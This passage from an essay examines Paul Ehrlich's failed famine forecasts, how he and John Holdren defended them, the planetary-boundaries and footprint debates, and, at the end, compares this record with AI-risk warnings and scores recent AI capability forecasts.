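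They also explained why the other categories show no deficit. For cropland, analysts count the year's harvest as demand and the year's growth as supply, and the two are nearly equal. A farmer who is ruining the soil therefore looks no different from one who is looking after it. Grazing land and built-up land balance for similar reasons. Forests show a large surplus because people cut less than a third of the wood that grows each year, but the method does not register the loss of old tropical forest.

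The carbon figure depends heavily on how fast the hypothetical forest grows. In 2008 people had 3.8 billion global hectares left after meeting their other needs, but the forest needed 10.0 billion to absorb their carbon. If it absorbed carbon 2.6 times as fast, it would fit in the available space and eliminate the overshoot. Many tree plantations grow that fast. Blomqvist and colleagues calculated that planting eucalyptus on less than half the area of the United States would reduce humanity's footprint to one Earth, though they added that no ecologist would recommend it.

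Rees and Wackernagel (2013), who invented the method, replied in *The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth* that carbon was only 55 percent of the total footprint. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism that carbon makes up all of the excess. Their answer on forests was better. They had used the rate at which real forests absorb carbon, and if forests were absorbing it 2.6 times as fast, it would not be building up in the air.

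Rees and Wackernagel agreed that their accounts miss damaged soil and overfished seas. They said that no consistent worldwide data existed, and that including this damage would only make the overshoot larger. They are probably right that the overshoot would be larger, but a method that can't detect soil loss provides no evidence of how serious it is. *The Ecological Footprint Remains a Misleading Metric of Global Sustainability* (2013) recommended measuring greenhouse gases directly in tons and most other damage locally.

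The dispute matters for the famine forecasts because "1.73 Earths" can be mistaken for a measure of carrying capacity, which would imply that the planet could feed fewer than five billion people. The cropland part of the footprint balances by construction, so it would look much the same whether harvests were secure or about to fail. Carbon makes up about 60 percent of the world's footprint (Lee, Chai and Wu, 2021, *Taiwan's ecological footprint and overshoot day*). If people stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air but their numbers and diets stayed the same, the figure would fall from 1.73 Earths to about 0.7.

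### Nine planetary boundaries

In 2009, the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues named nine processes to consider separately instead of adding everything up in one unit. These processes keep the planet in roughly the condition it has had for the past 12,000 years, the period in which people developed farming and cities. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, which Rockström now directs, checks all nine every year.

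For each process, scientists choose one or two measures and estimate their natural levels. They then look for the range in which the risk of serious and lasting change rises. They put the boundary at the safe end of that range and a second line, marking high risk, at the other end. The table gives one measure for each process, taken from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025).

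| Process | Measure | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Carbon dioxide, parts per million | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Living things | Extinctions per million species each year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 |
| Land | Share of original forest remaining | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Fresh water | Share of land where people have disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| Nutrients | Nitrogen fixed for farming, million tons a year | 62 | 82 | 165 |
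| Ocean acidity | Aragonite saturation (lower is worse for shells) | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| New substances | Share of synthetic chemicals released without proper testing | 0% | None | Above 0% |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Ozone layer | Average thickness, Dobson units | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |

People had crossed seven of the nine boundaries, all but the last two. The count was the same a year later in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), but conditions had worsened in all seven. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports that four are in the high-risk zone: climate, living things, nutrients and new substances. Climate is in that zone because its second measure, the extra heat the atmosphere traps, is about twice the high-risk level.

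The number of planetary boundaries crossed has risen from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and then seven, according to the German broadcaster DW. Part of the rise is real deterioration, but part comes from better measurement and new definitions. In 2009 scientists had not yet set a limit for new substances. The boundary for ocean acidity, where lower values mean more acidic water, was about 2.75 until 2025, when researchers raised it to 2.86 after revising their estimate of the natural level. The oceans are becoming more acidic, but they crossed the boundary that year because of this revision. The 2025 value of 2.84 would have been on the safe side of the old boundary.

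### Whether every process has a global limit

In 2012 Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute argued that six of the nine processes in the planetary boundaries framework, including land use, fresh water, nitrogen and the loss of species, have no global tipping point. A global total can hide problems in some regions, as India's average hides Punjab's falling water table, or look dangerous even though most regions are fine.

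Some conservationists object for a different reason. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that there is no good evidence of a single point at which species loss tips the whole planet into a new state. They worried that a "safe" limit would encourage governments to tolerate losses up to that limit.

Rockström and his co-authors had already conceded much of this in 2009, writing that several of the nine processes have no known global threshold. They argue that a boundary marks rising risk. *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the oceanographer Katherine Richardson compares crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which does not guarantee a heart attack but makes one more likely. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research also warns that global progress on aerosols can hide dangerous air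 in some regions.

This is a sensible defence, but it makes "seven out of nine" less informative than it sounds. The nine limits differ in kind. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere and warms the whole planet, so it makes sense to set one limit for the world. The limit of zero for untested chemicals is a rule about safety testing, and any industrial society would cross it, however harmless its chemicals turned out to be.

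The nitrogen boundary is the oddest one to cite in support of the famine forecasts. Farmers crossed it largely by using factory-made fertiliser to grow the food that Ehrlich had thought they could not grow. Without that fertiliser, they could feed only about half of today's population.

### Better lives on a damaged planet

If people depend on nature, damage to nature should make their lives worse. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a study organised by the United Nations in the early 2000s, found that 15 of the 24 benefits of nature it examined, including fresh water, wild fish and flood protection, were in decline. Yet people were living longer and earning more. In *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox*, Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues (2010) considered four explanations for this apparent contradiction.

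The first explanation is that researchers had measured well-being wrongly. *The Environmentalist's Paradox* (Beardsley, 2010) notes that the usual measure is the Human Development Index, which combines schooling, life expectancy and income. One objection is that such indexes mostly record present wealth, so a country can score well while it uses up resources that later generations will need. But a measurement error can't explain why people live longer. Raudsepp-Hearne and her co-authors judged the gains to be real and thought that each of the other three explanations was probably part of the answer, according to *Researchers analyze 'the environmentalist's paradox'* (2010), a summary of their paper.

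One of the three explanations is that food matters more to people than nature's other benefits, and food production had risen. Crops, livestock and farmed fish were among the few benefits in the assessment that had grown. This explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to replace famine with environmental damage as the test of Ehrlich's theory, because if food matters most, the food supply was the right thing to watch in 1968, and Ehrlich was wrong about it.

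Another is that technology has made people less dependent on the ecosystems around them. A city with a treatment plant can draw drinking water from a dirty river, and a region with a failed harvest can import grain. People still depend on nature, though, because the grain has to grow somewhere, and poor people often lack both treatment plants and the money for imports.

The last explanation is that the damage may already be serious but take decades to affect people, as with groundwater in Punjab. The Ehrlichs' defense depends on this explanation, and it is partly right for the climate, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and the oceans warm slowly. But it gives no date by which the harm must appear, so even the rise in world life expectancy to about 73 years since the paper came out, despite the pandemic, does not count against it. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues concluded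 that ecologists had convincingly documented the decline of ecosystems but did not adequately understand how it would affect people.

### Learning or retreat

There is a good case that the Ehrlichs changed their emphasis in response to new evidence. Most of the evidence on global warming and the ozone layer came after 1968. They had also written about the climate long before 2009, in a 1977 textbook and in *The Population Explosion* in 1990, so they did not invent the concern to rescue a failed forecast. As carbon dioxide rose by a third, good scientists would have widened their concerns beyond grain.

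The new measures can also improve, which makes them better than a prediction of disaster with no date. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is slowly recovering. Climate scientists predicted decades ago that rising carbon dioxide would warm the world, and a lack of warming would have proved them wrong.

But the climate evidence supports a different theory from the one in *The Population Bomb*, which was about births and food in poor countries. The average American is now responsible for about 14 tons of carbon dioxide a year and the average Indian for about 2. Rees and Wackernagel put carbon at only 7 percent of Tanzania's footprint in 2008, although Tanzanian women were having more than five children each. Population still matters, because a country's emissions are its population multiplied by its emissions per person.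 Yet the countries whose population growth most alarmed the famine forecasters contributed little to warming.

A count of crossed planetary boundaries therefore cannot vindicate the famine forecast. Population Connection, the group that Ehrlich co-founded, reported the count under the headline *Pushing closer to catastrophe*. The report may reasonably make readers more worried about the future, but it gives them no reason to think that hundreds of millions of people nearly starved in the 1970s. By the tests of a fair defence, worry about the climate is a well-supported new belief. It becomes a retreat from the forecast when the Ehrlichs use it to call *The Population Bomb* too optimistic, even though the book predicted too many deaths.

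The 2013 paper's forecast of collapse is also much harder to test than Ehrlich's forecast of famine, which could have been refuted within ten years. A collapse may be gradual, may have any of several causes and may come as late as the end of the century, so nobody who read the paper as an adult is likely to find out whether the forecast was wrong.

### From environmental damage to mass death

The evidence of damage is strong and does not depend on Ehrlich's record. From January 2023 to September 2025, heat severe enough to bleach coral affected about 84 percent of the world's reef area, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Monsoon floods in 2025 affected more than 6.9 million people in Pakistan. The rise in carbon dioxide and temperature is supported by thousands of measurements from people who compete to find one another's mistakes.

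Predicting that billions will die requires several more steps. Warming has to cut harvests by more than farmers can make up elsewhere, the shortage has to last longer than the world's grain stocks, and trade and relief have to fail to get enough food to people who cannot pay for it. Each step is possible, but evidence that harvests will fall that far doesn't show that the other steps will follow.

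Andrew Hultgren and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each degree of warming cuts world food production by about 120 calories per person per day, even after farmers adapt. Three degrees would therefore cut it by about 360 calories, or 12 percent of the roughly 3,000 now available. That would be a grave loss, especially for people who already spend half their income on food, and it could easily increase deaths from hunger. The loss is measured against production in a cooler world, so harvests could still grow if farmers' other improvements outweighed it. Because the estimate is an average, it leaves out the danger of several large harvests failing in the same year.

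The later steps depend on politics. *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization*, a review of the medical literature, argues that a heatwave is unlikely to bring down a civilisation, or even ruin an economy for a decade, without social causes as well. The review gives the example of Syria, where some researchers think that damaged crops and migration to the cities helped start the civil war in 2011. War and oppressive government also contributed to most famines since the 1960s.

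*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines societal collapse as a steep decline in a society's ability to provide essentials such as food, housing and security, and treats collapse caused by climate change as a "non-negligible possibility". That possibility justifies a great deal of effort at prevention, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. But calling collapse a non-negligible possibility is a much weaker claim than the Ehrlichs' view that it is likely.

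The Ehrlichs based the stronger claim partly on the collapse of nearly every earlier civilisation. But those civilisations were regional, and most could not import food in bulk from another continent, as India did in 1966. The Ehrlichs could answer that connected regions can also fail together, and the rice panic of 2008 partly supports this.

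## Why the forecasters kept their scientific standing

Paul Ehrlich's failed forecasts did little harm to his reputation among scientists. In 1990, the year he paid Julian Simon for losing their bet on metal prices, he won a MacArthur Fellowship. He also won the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives in fields the Nobel Prizes do not cover. John Holdren, who had joined him in the bet, became President Barack Obama's science adviser in 2009. Critics see such honours as a sign that scientists do not hold famous colleagues to account. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on what the honours were for.

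### What the honours rewarded

Ehrlich was already a respected biologist when he became famous. In 1964 he and the botanist Peter Raven published a paper on coevolution, in which two interacting species drive each other's evolution. A plant that evolves a bitter or poisonous chemical escapes most of the insects that eat it. If some caterpillars then evolve a tolerance, they gain a food that few rivals can use, and any plant with a new chemical gains an advantage in turn. This helped explain why plants make so many compounds they don't seem to need. Dorling (2026), in the *Nature* article *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, calls the paper Ehrlich's most important work. Later researchers found that other factors matter more in the relationship between butterflies and plants, but the paper still influences their work.

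Ehrlich also studied checkerspot butterflies for decades, many of them at Jasper Ridge, a reserve on Stanford's land. The butterflies there looked like one population but turned out to be several, which grew and shrank separately and could die out one at a time. Conservationists care about this because a species scattered in small groups can be in more danger than one would expect from its total number.

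The table separates this research from Paul Ehrlich's work on human population. Most of the details come from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), the MacArthur Foundation (1990) and the Royal Society.

| Honour | Year | Reason or known basis | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, member | 1985 | Original research | Biology |
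| MacArthur Fellowship | 1990 | Checkerspot research and "alerting the public to the problems of overpopulation" | Both |
| Crafoord Prize, with Edward O. Wilson | 1990 | Dynamics and genetics of fragmented populations | Biology |
| UN Sasakawa Prize, with Anne Ehrlich | 1994 | Joint environmental work | Mainly population and resources |
| Heinz Award, with Anne Ehrlich | 1995 | Joint environmental work | Mainly population and resources |
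| Tyler Prize, with Anne Ehrlich | 1998 | Joint environmental work | Mainly population and resources |
| Royal Society, foreign member | 2012 | Profile describes coevolution and his campaign on overpopulation | Both |

Ehrlich's Crafoord Prize was plainly for biology. The MacArthur Foundation's profile praises both his biology and his work on population, but it lists a book from 2004, so at least some of it was written after the award. His butterfly research is a poor explanation for the three prizes he shared with his wife, since they worked together mostly on population, resources and the environment. Kovarik agrees that people often honoured Ehrlich for the warnings themselves.

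By comparison, Lester Brown had no separate body of biological research, but he still received a MacArthur Fellowship in 1986 and the Blue Planet Prize, a Japanese environmental award, in 1994. His main achievements were his research institute and his reports on food and the environment, so at least some prize committees must have valued the work that contained the warnings. They may have valued its data and its attention to neglected problems more than its forecasts.

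Ehrlich's work on population also entered the scientific literature. A 1971 article in *Science* by Ehrlich and Holdren led to a formula that environmental scientists still teach:

impact on the environment = population × affluence × technology

In the formula impact = population × affluence × technology, affluence means consumption per person, and technology means the damage done by each unit of consumption. Dorling objects that population cancels out, because affluence is total consumption divided by population, and multiplying it by population leaves only total consumption × technology. He concludes that the damage has nothing to do with the number of people. His algebra is right, but his conclusion is wrong because total consumption depends on how many people are consuming. If the population doubles and everyone's consumption stays the same, total consumption doubles. The formula is true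 by definition, so it cannot support a forecast of famine without separate evidence about farming.

### A concern that many scientists shared

Scientists who agreed with Ehrlich about the danger of population growth had less reason to shun him. In October 1993, 58 scientific academies signed a statement in New Delhi that called for zero population growth within the lifetime of today's children. The African Academy of Sciences declined to sign, arguing that people were an important resource for Africa's development. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes recalls in *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?*, an essay for Prickly Paradigm Press, that when climate scientists were asked what to do about warming, they used to answer, "Address population growth." She thought this was the wrong focus because fossil fuels were the main cause of warming.

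The academies' support for slower population growth is good evidence that worry about population was respectable, but not that scientists accepted the famine forecasts. The academies did not predict hundreds of millions of deaths by a given year. A committee of the US National Research Council had been even more cautious in 1986. It concluded that slower population growth would help most poor countries but rejected some of the more alarming claims about resources. A scientist could therefore think that Ehrlich had exaggerated a real problem and still see no reason to deny him a prize.

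### Who was keeping score

Biologists tested Ehrlich's coevolution paper, corrected parts of it and kept what was useful. The famine forecasts, which had appeared in a cheap paperback and in magazines such as *Mademoiselle*, received no similar scrutiny. No academy regularly reviews its members' public predictions, and election is normally for life. A committee judging his research on butterflies would also have had no obvious reason to look up the forecasts.

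Those who checked the predictions against events were mostly economists and journalists, such as Julian Simon and Ronald Bailey. Their conclusions had little influence on the biologists who nominated Ehrlich for prizes. The committees that honoured his environmental warnings are harder to excuse, because by 1990 it was clear that the famines predicted for the 1970s had not happened.

Television kept Ehrlich famous in the meantime. He was a lively guest who gave definite answers, and he also worked as a correspondent for NBC News. His fame could strengthen his standing among scientists. In *Dr. Paul R. Ehrlich*, Strittholt, the director of an American conservation institute, remembers watching him on *The Tonight Show* while in high school in the early 1970s and being "hooked" on biology. Ehrlich was also close to the reporters who covered his subject. He and Anne were among the first academic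 members of the Society of Environmental Journalists and donated to it for many years (SEJ, 2026).

These examples make it plausible that broadcasters preferred a confident forecaster to a careful one, which would fit Philip Tetlock's finding about famous experts. But the coevolution paper and Ehrlich's promotion to full professor came before his television career. Fame explains why the public kept hearing from him better than it explains why he won the Crafoord Prize.

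### John Holdren before the Senate

Holdren's confirmation in 2009 was a rare occasion when someone with power over a scientist's career asked about old forecasts. Holdren was a physicist at Harvard, a member of two national academies and a former president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In January, before the hearing, a column in The Patriot Post (2009) listed eight questions for senators. The first was about disasters that he and Ehrlich had predicted, though the column expected the nomination to "sail through".

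The Senate Commerce Committee questioned him on 12 February. Only David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, challenged him on the forecasts, in an exchange of about ten minutes. *Senate Hearing 111-408* contains the transcript and his written answers.

Vitter began with a 1971 forecast by Holdren and Ehrlich that some form of ecological catastrophe, if not nuclear war, seemed "almost certain to overtake us before the end of the century". He asked whether this was a responsible prediction. Holdren replied that even at 26 he had had "the good sense to hedge" by writing "almost certain". He also distinguished predictions from descriptions of dangers that people might avoid, and said he had wanted to make people change direction. Vitter answered that he would call "seems almost certain" a prediction.

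Vitter was right about that. "Almost certain" suggests a probability of perhaps 95 percent, which leaves little room for error, so a forecaster who is that confident should lose a lot of credibility when the event does not happen.

In his written answers Holdren added several of the defences that Tetlock catalogued. He argued that the world had escaped nuclear war at least as much by luck as by skill. This close-call defence is reasonable, given the number of Cold War false alarms. He also wrote that there was no agreed definition of an ecological catastrophe, and that some reasonable people thought several were already happening, such as the rapid extinction of species and the collapse of shark and tuna populations. This makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, because the forecasters had not said beforehand what would count as a catastrophe.

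He also credited environmental laws with reducing the dangers. That is partly convincing, because American air and water did become cleaner. But two of the laws he named, the National Environmental Policy Act and the Clean Air Act of 1970, were already in force when the forecast came out in 1971. The forecast was also meant to apply to the rest of the world, where Congress had no power over pollution or forests.

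In 1973 Holdren recommended that American fertility fall well below replacement, because he thought 280 million people in 2040 would probably be too many. *Population and the American Predicament*, a reprint of his article by Negative Population Growth, gets that number from a simple projection. The country had 210 million people in 1973, and replacement fertility without immigration would eventually have added another 70 million. Immigration continued, and the population passed 280 million around 2000, four decades earlier than projected. It had reached 304 million by the time of the hearing.

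Holdren told Vitter that he no longer thought it productive to look for an ideal population, and that nobody knew the right number. When Vitter asked whether government should set one, Holdren said no. He thought governments should look after the health, education and opportunities of their people, and added that birth rates tend to fall when women have these things. This was a real change of position, but he did not say whether his old judgement that 280 million would be too many had proved right.

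Vitter then said that in 1986 Holdren had predicted that global warming could kill a billion people by 2020. The claim comes from a sentence in Ehrlich's book *The Machinery of Nature* that reports Holdren's view. *John ‘Halloween’ Holdren Remembered* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science, quotes the sentence as beginning "it is possible that". Holdren denied that the statement had ever been a prediction. He thought such a death toll unlikely but possible if the climate crossed a tipping point and harvests collapsed. When Vitter pressed him, he repeated, "It could happen."

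Some critics reported this as a much stronger claim. The American Spectator's *Dr. Doom* printed a correspondent's account that Vitter had made Holdren admit three times that a billion people "will die". Vitter made the same mistake in a later written question, and Holdren corrected him.

Holdren said only that famine could kill a billion people before 2020, so his claim is not refuted because it didn't happen. But it was already hard to defend in February 2009, because famine would have had to kill about 92 million people a year, when roughly 55 million died each year from all causes. Holdren also argued that the danger justified "considerable effort" at prevention, which depends on how likely it was. A 1 percent chance of a billion deaths amounts to ten million expected deaths, while a one-in-ten-million chance amounts to a hundred. He gave no probability, so senators could not tell how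 serious a danger he meant.

When asked to define fear-mongering, Holdren wrote that it means raising alarm about dangers one knows to be imaginary or exaggerated. He compared his own warnings to telling a homeowner to buy smoke alarms and insurance because the house could burn down. The comparison suits the climate statement, but the 1971 sentence was more like telling the homeowner that the house was almost certain to burn down.

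His answer about sea level was better, because he gave his evidence and had changed his number when the evidence changed. He had once said that the oceans could rise by up to 13 feet by 2100, far more than the 7 to 25 inches in the main international report on climate science. He explained that the report left out rapid melting of the ice sheets because scientists could not yet model it, and that his own figure came from past warm periods. He said newer studies had put the upper limit at 3.3 to 6.6 feet, and he now used that range.

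Vitter's questions did not endanger Holdren's nomination. Physics Today's *Space debris shadows stimulus passage senate hearings* described them as the only friction in the hearing. According to the American Institute of Physics report *Senate Confirms Holdren as new OSTP Director* (2009), a Democratic senator delayed the vote to gain leverage in a dispute over Cuba. The Senate confirmed Holdren on 19 March by voice vote, without debate.

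### The dispute over *Ecoscience*

A few months later, critics turned to *Ecoscience* (1977), a textbook of more than a thousand pages by Paul and Anne Ehrlich and Holdren. On 22 July 2009 the Fox News host Glenn Beck said that Holdren had "proposed forcing abortions and putting sterilants in the drinking water". The fact-checking site PolitiFact gave this claim its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", in *Glenn Beck claims science czar John Holdren proposed forced abortions* (Farley, 2009).

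The authors surveyed a long list of ways to reduce births, and their attitude varied from one to the next.

| Measure | What the authors wrote | Did they recommend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Family planning, including abortion and voluntary sterilisation | Governments should expand it as fast as possible | Yes |
| Taxes and bonuses to encourage small families | Useful, but some would hurt poor families and their children | Some of them |
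| A sterilising capsule implanted at puberty and removed with official permission | Technically possible, with "obvious moral objections" | No |
| Sterilants in drinking water or staple foods | The idea horrifies people; no such substance exists, and using one would raise very difficult problems | No |
| Compulsory sterilisation in India | There was too little time left for education to work | Not openly, but they were sympathetic |
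| Compulsory abortion in the United States | The Constitution might allow it in a severe enough crisis | No |

On the last item, *Reformed radical?*, a critical article in the American Christian magazine WORLD, notes that the authors did not think the population at the time justified such laws. Elsewhere they called compulsory limits on family size unpalatable and wrote that milder methods would be far better. The Washington Spectator's *Talking Back to My TV* quotes PolitiFact's conclusion that the text "clearly does not support" Beck's claim. The Ehrlichs responded to the controversy by saying that they had described harsh measures but never advocated them.

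Beck's claim was false, but critics had a better argument, which was that the case for considering compulsion rested on a forecast that proved wrong in India. The authors thought compulsion deserved discussion because some countries "may ultimately have to resort" to it if birth rates did not fall quickly. They wrote that measures beyond family planning would "unquestionably be required" to stop population growth, perhaps even in rich countries. The Indian government retreated from compulsory sterilisation in 1977, when women there were having about five children each. By 2020 they were having about two, though officials had continued to use targets and payments that put pressure on poor women.

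Holdren also wrote to the Senate that he had "never supported government-funded sterilization", which does not fit easily with the textbook. In it, he and his co-authors had wanted voluntary sterilisation to be available at a cost everyone could afford, as part of programmes that governments should support. He may have taken the question to be about compulsory operations, which would make his answer easier to defend.

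### Whether Ehrlich encouraged coercion

The Ehrlichs' denial is not true of Paul Ehrlich's earlier work. In *The Population Bomb* he discussed a proposal to sterilise every Indian man with three or more children. He wrote that the United States should have pressed the Indian government to go ahead with it and should have sent helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

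Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, but he offers no evidence of how it did so, and recommending a policy is not the same as causing it. An Indian minister proposed compulsory sterilisation for fathers of three in 1967, before *The Population Bomb* came out. The mass operations of 1976–77 took place after Indira Gandhi had suspended civil liberties, and her son Sanjay drove the campaign. Dorling also credits the book with helping to make contraception and abortion available to more women.

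The Chinese link is weaker. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the one-child policy partly to a missile scientist, Song Jian, who came across European computer models of population and resources on a trip abroad in 1978. Western alarm about population did reach China, but through other writers. Ehrlich helped make coercion sound respectable to English-speaking readers, and he is responsible for what he recommended. Nobody has shown that either government would have acted differently without his writing.

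### The *60 Minutes* interview

On 1 January 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Ehrlich for a report on species extinction. The presenter, Scott Pelley, suggested that Ehrlich, at 90, might have lived to see a few of his "dire prophecies" fulfilled. Pelley told viewers that Ehrlich had been wrong about famine and that the Green Revolution had fed the world, then credited him with having warned in 1968 about greenhouse gases and the loss of wild places. The Washington Examiner was therefore unfair to complain that Pelley never said which prophecies he meant and that CBS had presented Ehrlich as an unblemished expert.

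The interview drew much criticism. Ehrlich answered within days on Twitter, in a reply that the blog Chicago Boyz reprinted. He blamed "the usual right-wing" and wrote, "If I'm always wrong so is science, since my work is always peer-reviewed". He said that *The Population Bomb* had been peer-reviewed too and that he had received "virtually every scientific honor". He admitted to "some mistakes, but no basic ones".

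Neither peer review nor scientific honours could vindicate Ehrlich's forecasts, though he cited both in his defence. Reviewers judge whether an argument is sound on the available evidence, and they cannot check a forecast before its date. Even if colleagues had approved every page of *The Population Bomb* in 1968, its predictions would still have had to be tested against the events of the 1970s. Holdren had written to the Senate in 2009 that in every field many peer-reviewed findings later turn out to be wrong. Ehrlich's prize is not evidence about famine either, because a committee that admired his butterfly research would have given it to him whether or not famine was coming.

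Ehrlich's remark about the right wing was partly accurate, because many of his loudest critics were conservatives or libertarians, though their politics had no bearing on whether his forecasts of starvation in the 1970s were right. The Washington Spectator found that on television only Beck and his Fox colleague Sean Hannity had reported the story about Holdren and forced sterilisation. False stories like that one made it easier for scientists to ignore better criticism from the same people.

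Ehrlich was milder in Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*. He said he would now "give different emphasis" to parts of *The Population Bomb*, and that a scientist who believed exactly the same things after fifty years must work in a dull field. This is a good principle, but a change of emphasis is a small correction for a book whose opening prediction failed.

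### The PNAS tribute

On 18 November 2026, eight months after Ehrlich's death, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a retrospective that called him a "visionary". Jerusalem Demsas described it in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas 2026), a column in The Argument, the liberal American magazine she edits. The retrospective was mostly about butterflies. Halfway through, it mentioned that Ehrlich's interests had extended to human population, and it gave one paragraph to *The Population Bomb*. It said that critics had objected to the book's tone and its "failed predictions" of global famine (quotation marks in the original).

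The paper may have used the quotation marks only to show that the words were the critics'. But many readers will take them as a sign of doubt, and the predictions clearly failed. The paper could have said so without quotation marks and without detracting from Ehrlich's work in biology.

Demsas accepts that a eulogy can leave out a person's faults. But she argues that anyone who calls a scientist a visionary must explain the vision, which in Ehrlich's case included sterilising Indian men. She compares the tribute with PNAS's retrospectives on Stephen Hawking and Daniel Kahneman. In 2025 physicists confirmed Hawking's 1971 prediction about merging black holes, and most of Kahneman's classic experiments on risk have held up. She reasons that a journal that celebrates successful predictions should also deal seriously with failed ones.

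Her argument is strong, but her headline overstates it, because Ehrlich was not wrong about coevolution or about how fast the world's population would grow. Her column and Dorling's obituary of Ehrlich in *Nature* also weaken his claim that only the right objected to his record. Dorling wrote eight months before the PNAS tribute that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth "has not proved to be justified", so scientific journals were not united in protecting him.

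The conservative responses were angrier. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, presented the tribute to readers of the website Townhall as a surprising honour for a controversial man. Rotter (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, wrote that all Ehrlich had needed to do in the past 25 years was say, "I was wrong. Thank God I was wrong." Ehrlich had admitted several errors, including the size of the famines and many of the dates, but he seldom sounded relieved and still insisted that the book was basically right.

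## How AI risk forecasters respond when forecasts come due

Critics now use Paul Ehrlich's record against a newer group of forecasters, who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and kill everyone. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) quotes his forecast that "the end will come" within fifteen years. It suggests that a reader in 2023 might attribute those words to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who had just written in *Time* that building a superhuman AI would most likely kill "literally everyone on Earth". The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) puts Ehrlich's *Mademoiselle* forecast beside a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, draws the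 same parallel for a university class on forecasting. He thinks charts and simulations give such warnings an "illusory objectivity".

Some of these comparisons ignore differences in wording. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the editorial's opening quotation leaves out the builders and presents the claim as his own. Yudkowsky's prediction applies only if somebody builds the machine, while Ehrlich's forecast on CBS had no condition.

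The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write a well-known AI forecast, rejected this kind of argument in 2024. He wrote that one false alarm cannot show that a different alarm is false, since anyone can also find dangers that people wrongly dismissed. He is right about single examples, but predictions of imminent mass death have failed often enough to justify starting out sceptical, and the evidence about AI has to overcome that scepticism.

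Some AI forecasts give a date by which a machine will have a given ability, and many of those dates have passed. Warnings that a particular model is dangerous to release can usually be checked within a few years. Most forecasts of catastrophe are not yet due, because they mostly give a probability that it will happen by 2100 or no date at all. Ehrlich was roughly right about how fast population would grow but wrong about its effects. Similarly, a forecaster could be right about how capable AI becomes but wrong that it will kill people.

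### Capability forecasts that were too slow

By late 2026, many forecasts of AI's abilities had come true earlier than predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting geopolitical events, were among those who most underestimated the pace of progress. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which AI Digest asked 421 people, most of whom already expected rapid progress, to forecast AI progress in 2025.

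| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
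| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Median of AI Digest's survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, end of 2025 | Median of AI Digest's survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | Median of AI Digest's survey | 2% | About 0.6% |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 the median forecast from more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

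Sceptics were sometimes right. *2025 in AI predictions* credits Marcus with predicting that no single system would complete more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem that year, which the same review marks as false. He could fairly say he was early, because OpenAI announced its solution within nine months of his deadline. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

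The economist Bryan Caplan, one of Ehrlich's critics, bet in January 2023 that no AI would earn A grades on five out of six of his economics exams by 2029. Within three months a new model got an A on one of the exams, and Caplan wrote that he expected to lose.

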